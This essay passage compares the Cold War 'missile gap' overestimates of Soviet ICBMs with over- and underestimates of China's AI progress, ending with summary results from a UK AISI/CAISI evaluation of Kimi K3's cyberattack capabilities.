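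| Made in | By | Estimated Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 by the end of 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| 1961, before September | Intelligence agencies jointly | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10 to 25 | 4 |

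The figure of four comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. In September 1961 the agencies explained that new information had caused a "sharp downward revision", according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, credits U-2 spy planes and Corona satellites with the intelligence breakthroughs that resolved the question. The United States had been ahead throughout.

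Much of the error came from comparing forecasts of how many missiles the Soviets could build with how many the United States planned to build. Until January 1960, the Defense Department did not present a forecast of how many the Soviets probably would build. The Air Force, which gained most from a large threat, consistently gave the highest numbers. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

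By then the United States had acted on the belief. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led it to begin or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, and to fund new science studies and student financial aid. Better intelligence helped the government make sounder decisions about buying weapons in 1962 and 1963, but it did not undo all the effects of the earlier belief. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned missile force was based on an exaggerated estimate and might provoke a Soviet buildup. Officials still settled on 1,200 ICBMs. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified document published by The Black Vault, though they may have wanted a large force regardless of what the United States did.

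The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) uses the missile gap as an example of a "mistaken sprint" for new weapons and urges leaders to study rivals' abilities soberly before starting another. The similarities with 2025 are mostly political. People with something to gain repeated the most alarming number, as some reporters did with the lower end of Sacks's range, and policies outlasted the estimates that had helped to justify them.

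Sacks's error was much smaller than the CIA's in early 1960, when its forecast of Soviet missiles was 18 times too high and put the wrong country ahead. Sacks was right about which country led and wrong by a few months at most. Errors about models are also easier to catch. The Soviet Union was a closed country and could hide its missiles, whereas anyone could download R1 and test it on the day it came out. DeepSeek's chip stock was a better parallel to the missiles, since outsiders could only estimate it.

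On the other hand, satellites could show how many missiles the Soviets had, but testing can't determine whether mathematics or cybersecurity should count for more in a comparison of AI models. The American response also differed, since the government bought weapons after 1957, while two of its main AI decisions in 2025 allowed companies to sell more chips to the supposed rival.

### The opposite error

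Americans have also underestimated Chinese AI, sometimes by more than Sacks overestimated it. Chow writes that when the first chip controls came out in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead. On Epoch's index, the gap since 2023 peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched the original GPT-4.

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the American lead appeared to shrink from months to weeks, which surprised "many in Washington", according to Chow. Officials who followed Epoch's index had less reason to be surprised, since K3 was close to the index's trend. But in the previous ten months they had also heard the Commerce secretary say that DeepSeek was far behind and the president say that America led by a lot. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows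 what's going on."

Underestimating a rival can be as harmful as overestimating it. An official who thinks China is far behind may sell it chips too freely or put off preparing for what its models can do. The same official can also make both mistakes about one model. K3's coding scores surprised people who thought China was far behind, while its rank could lead others to overestimate how useful it is in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

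Yet K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. An official who learned only that K3 was well behind the frontier could have missed that danger.
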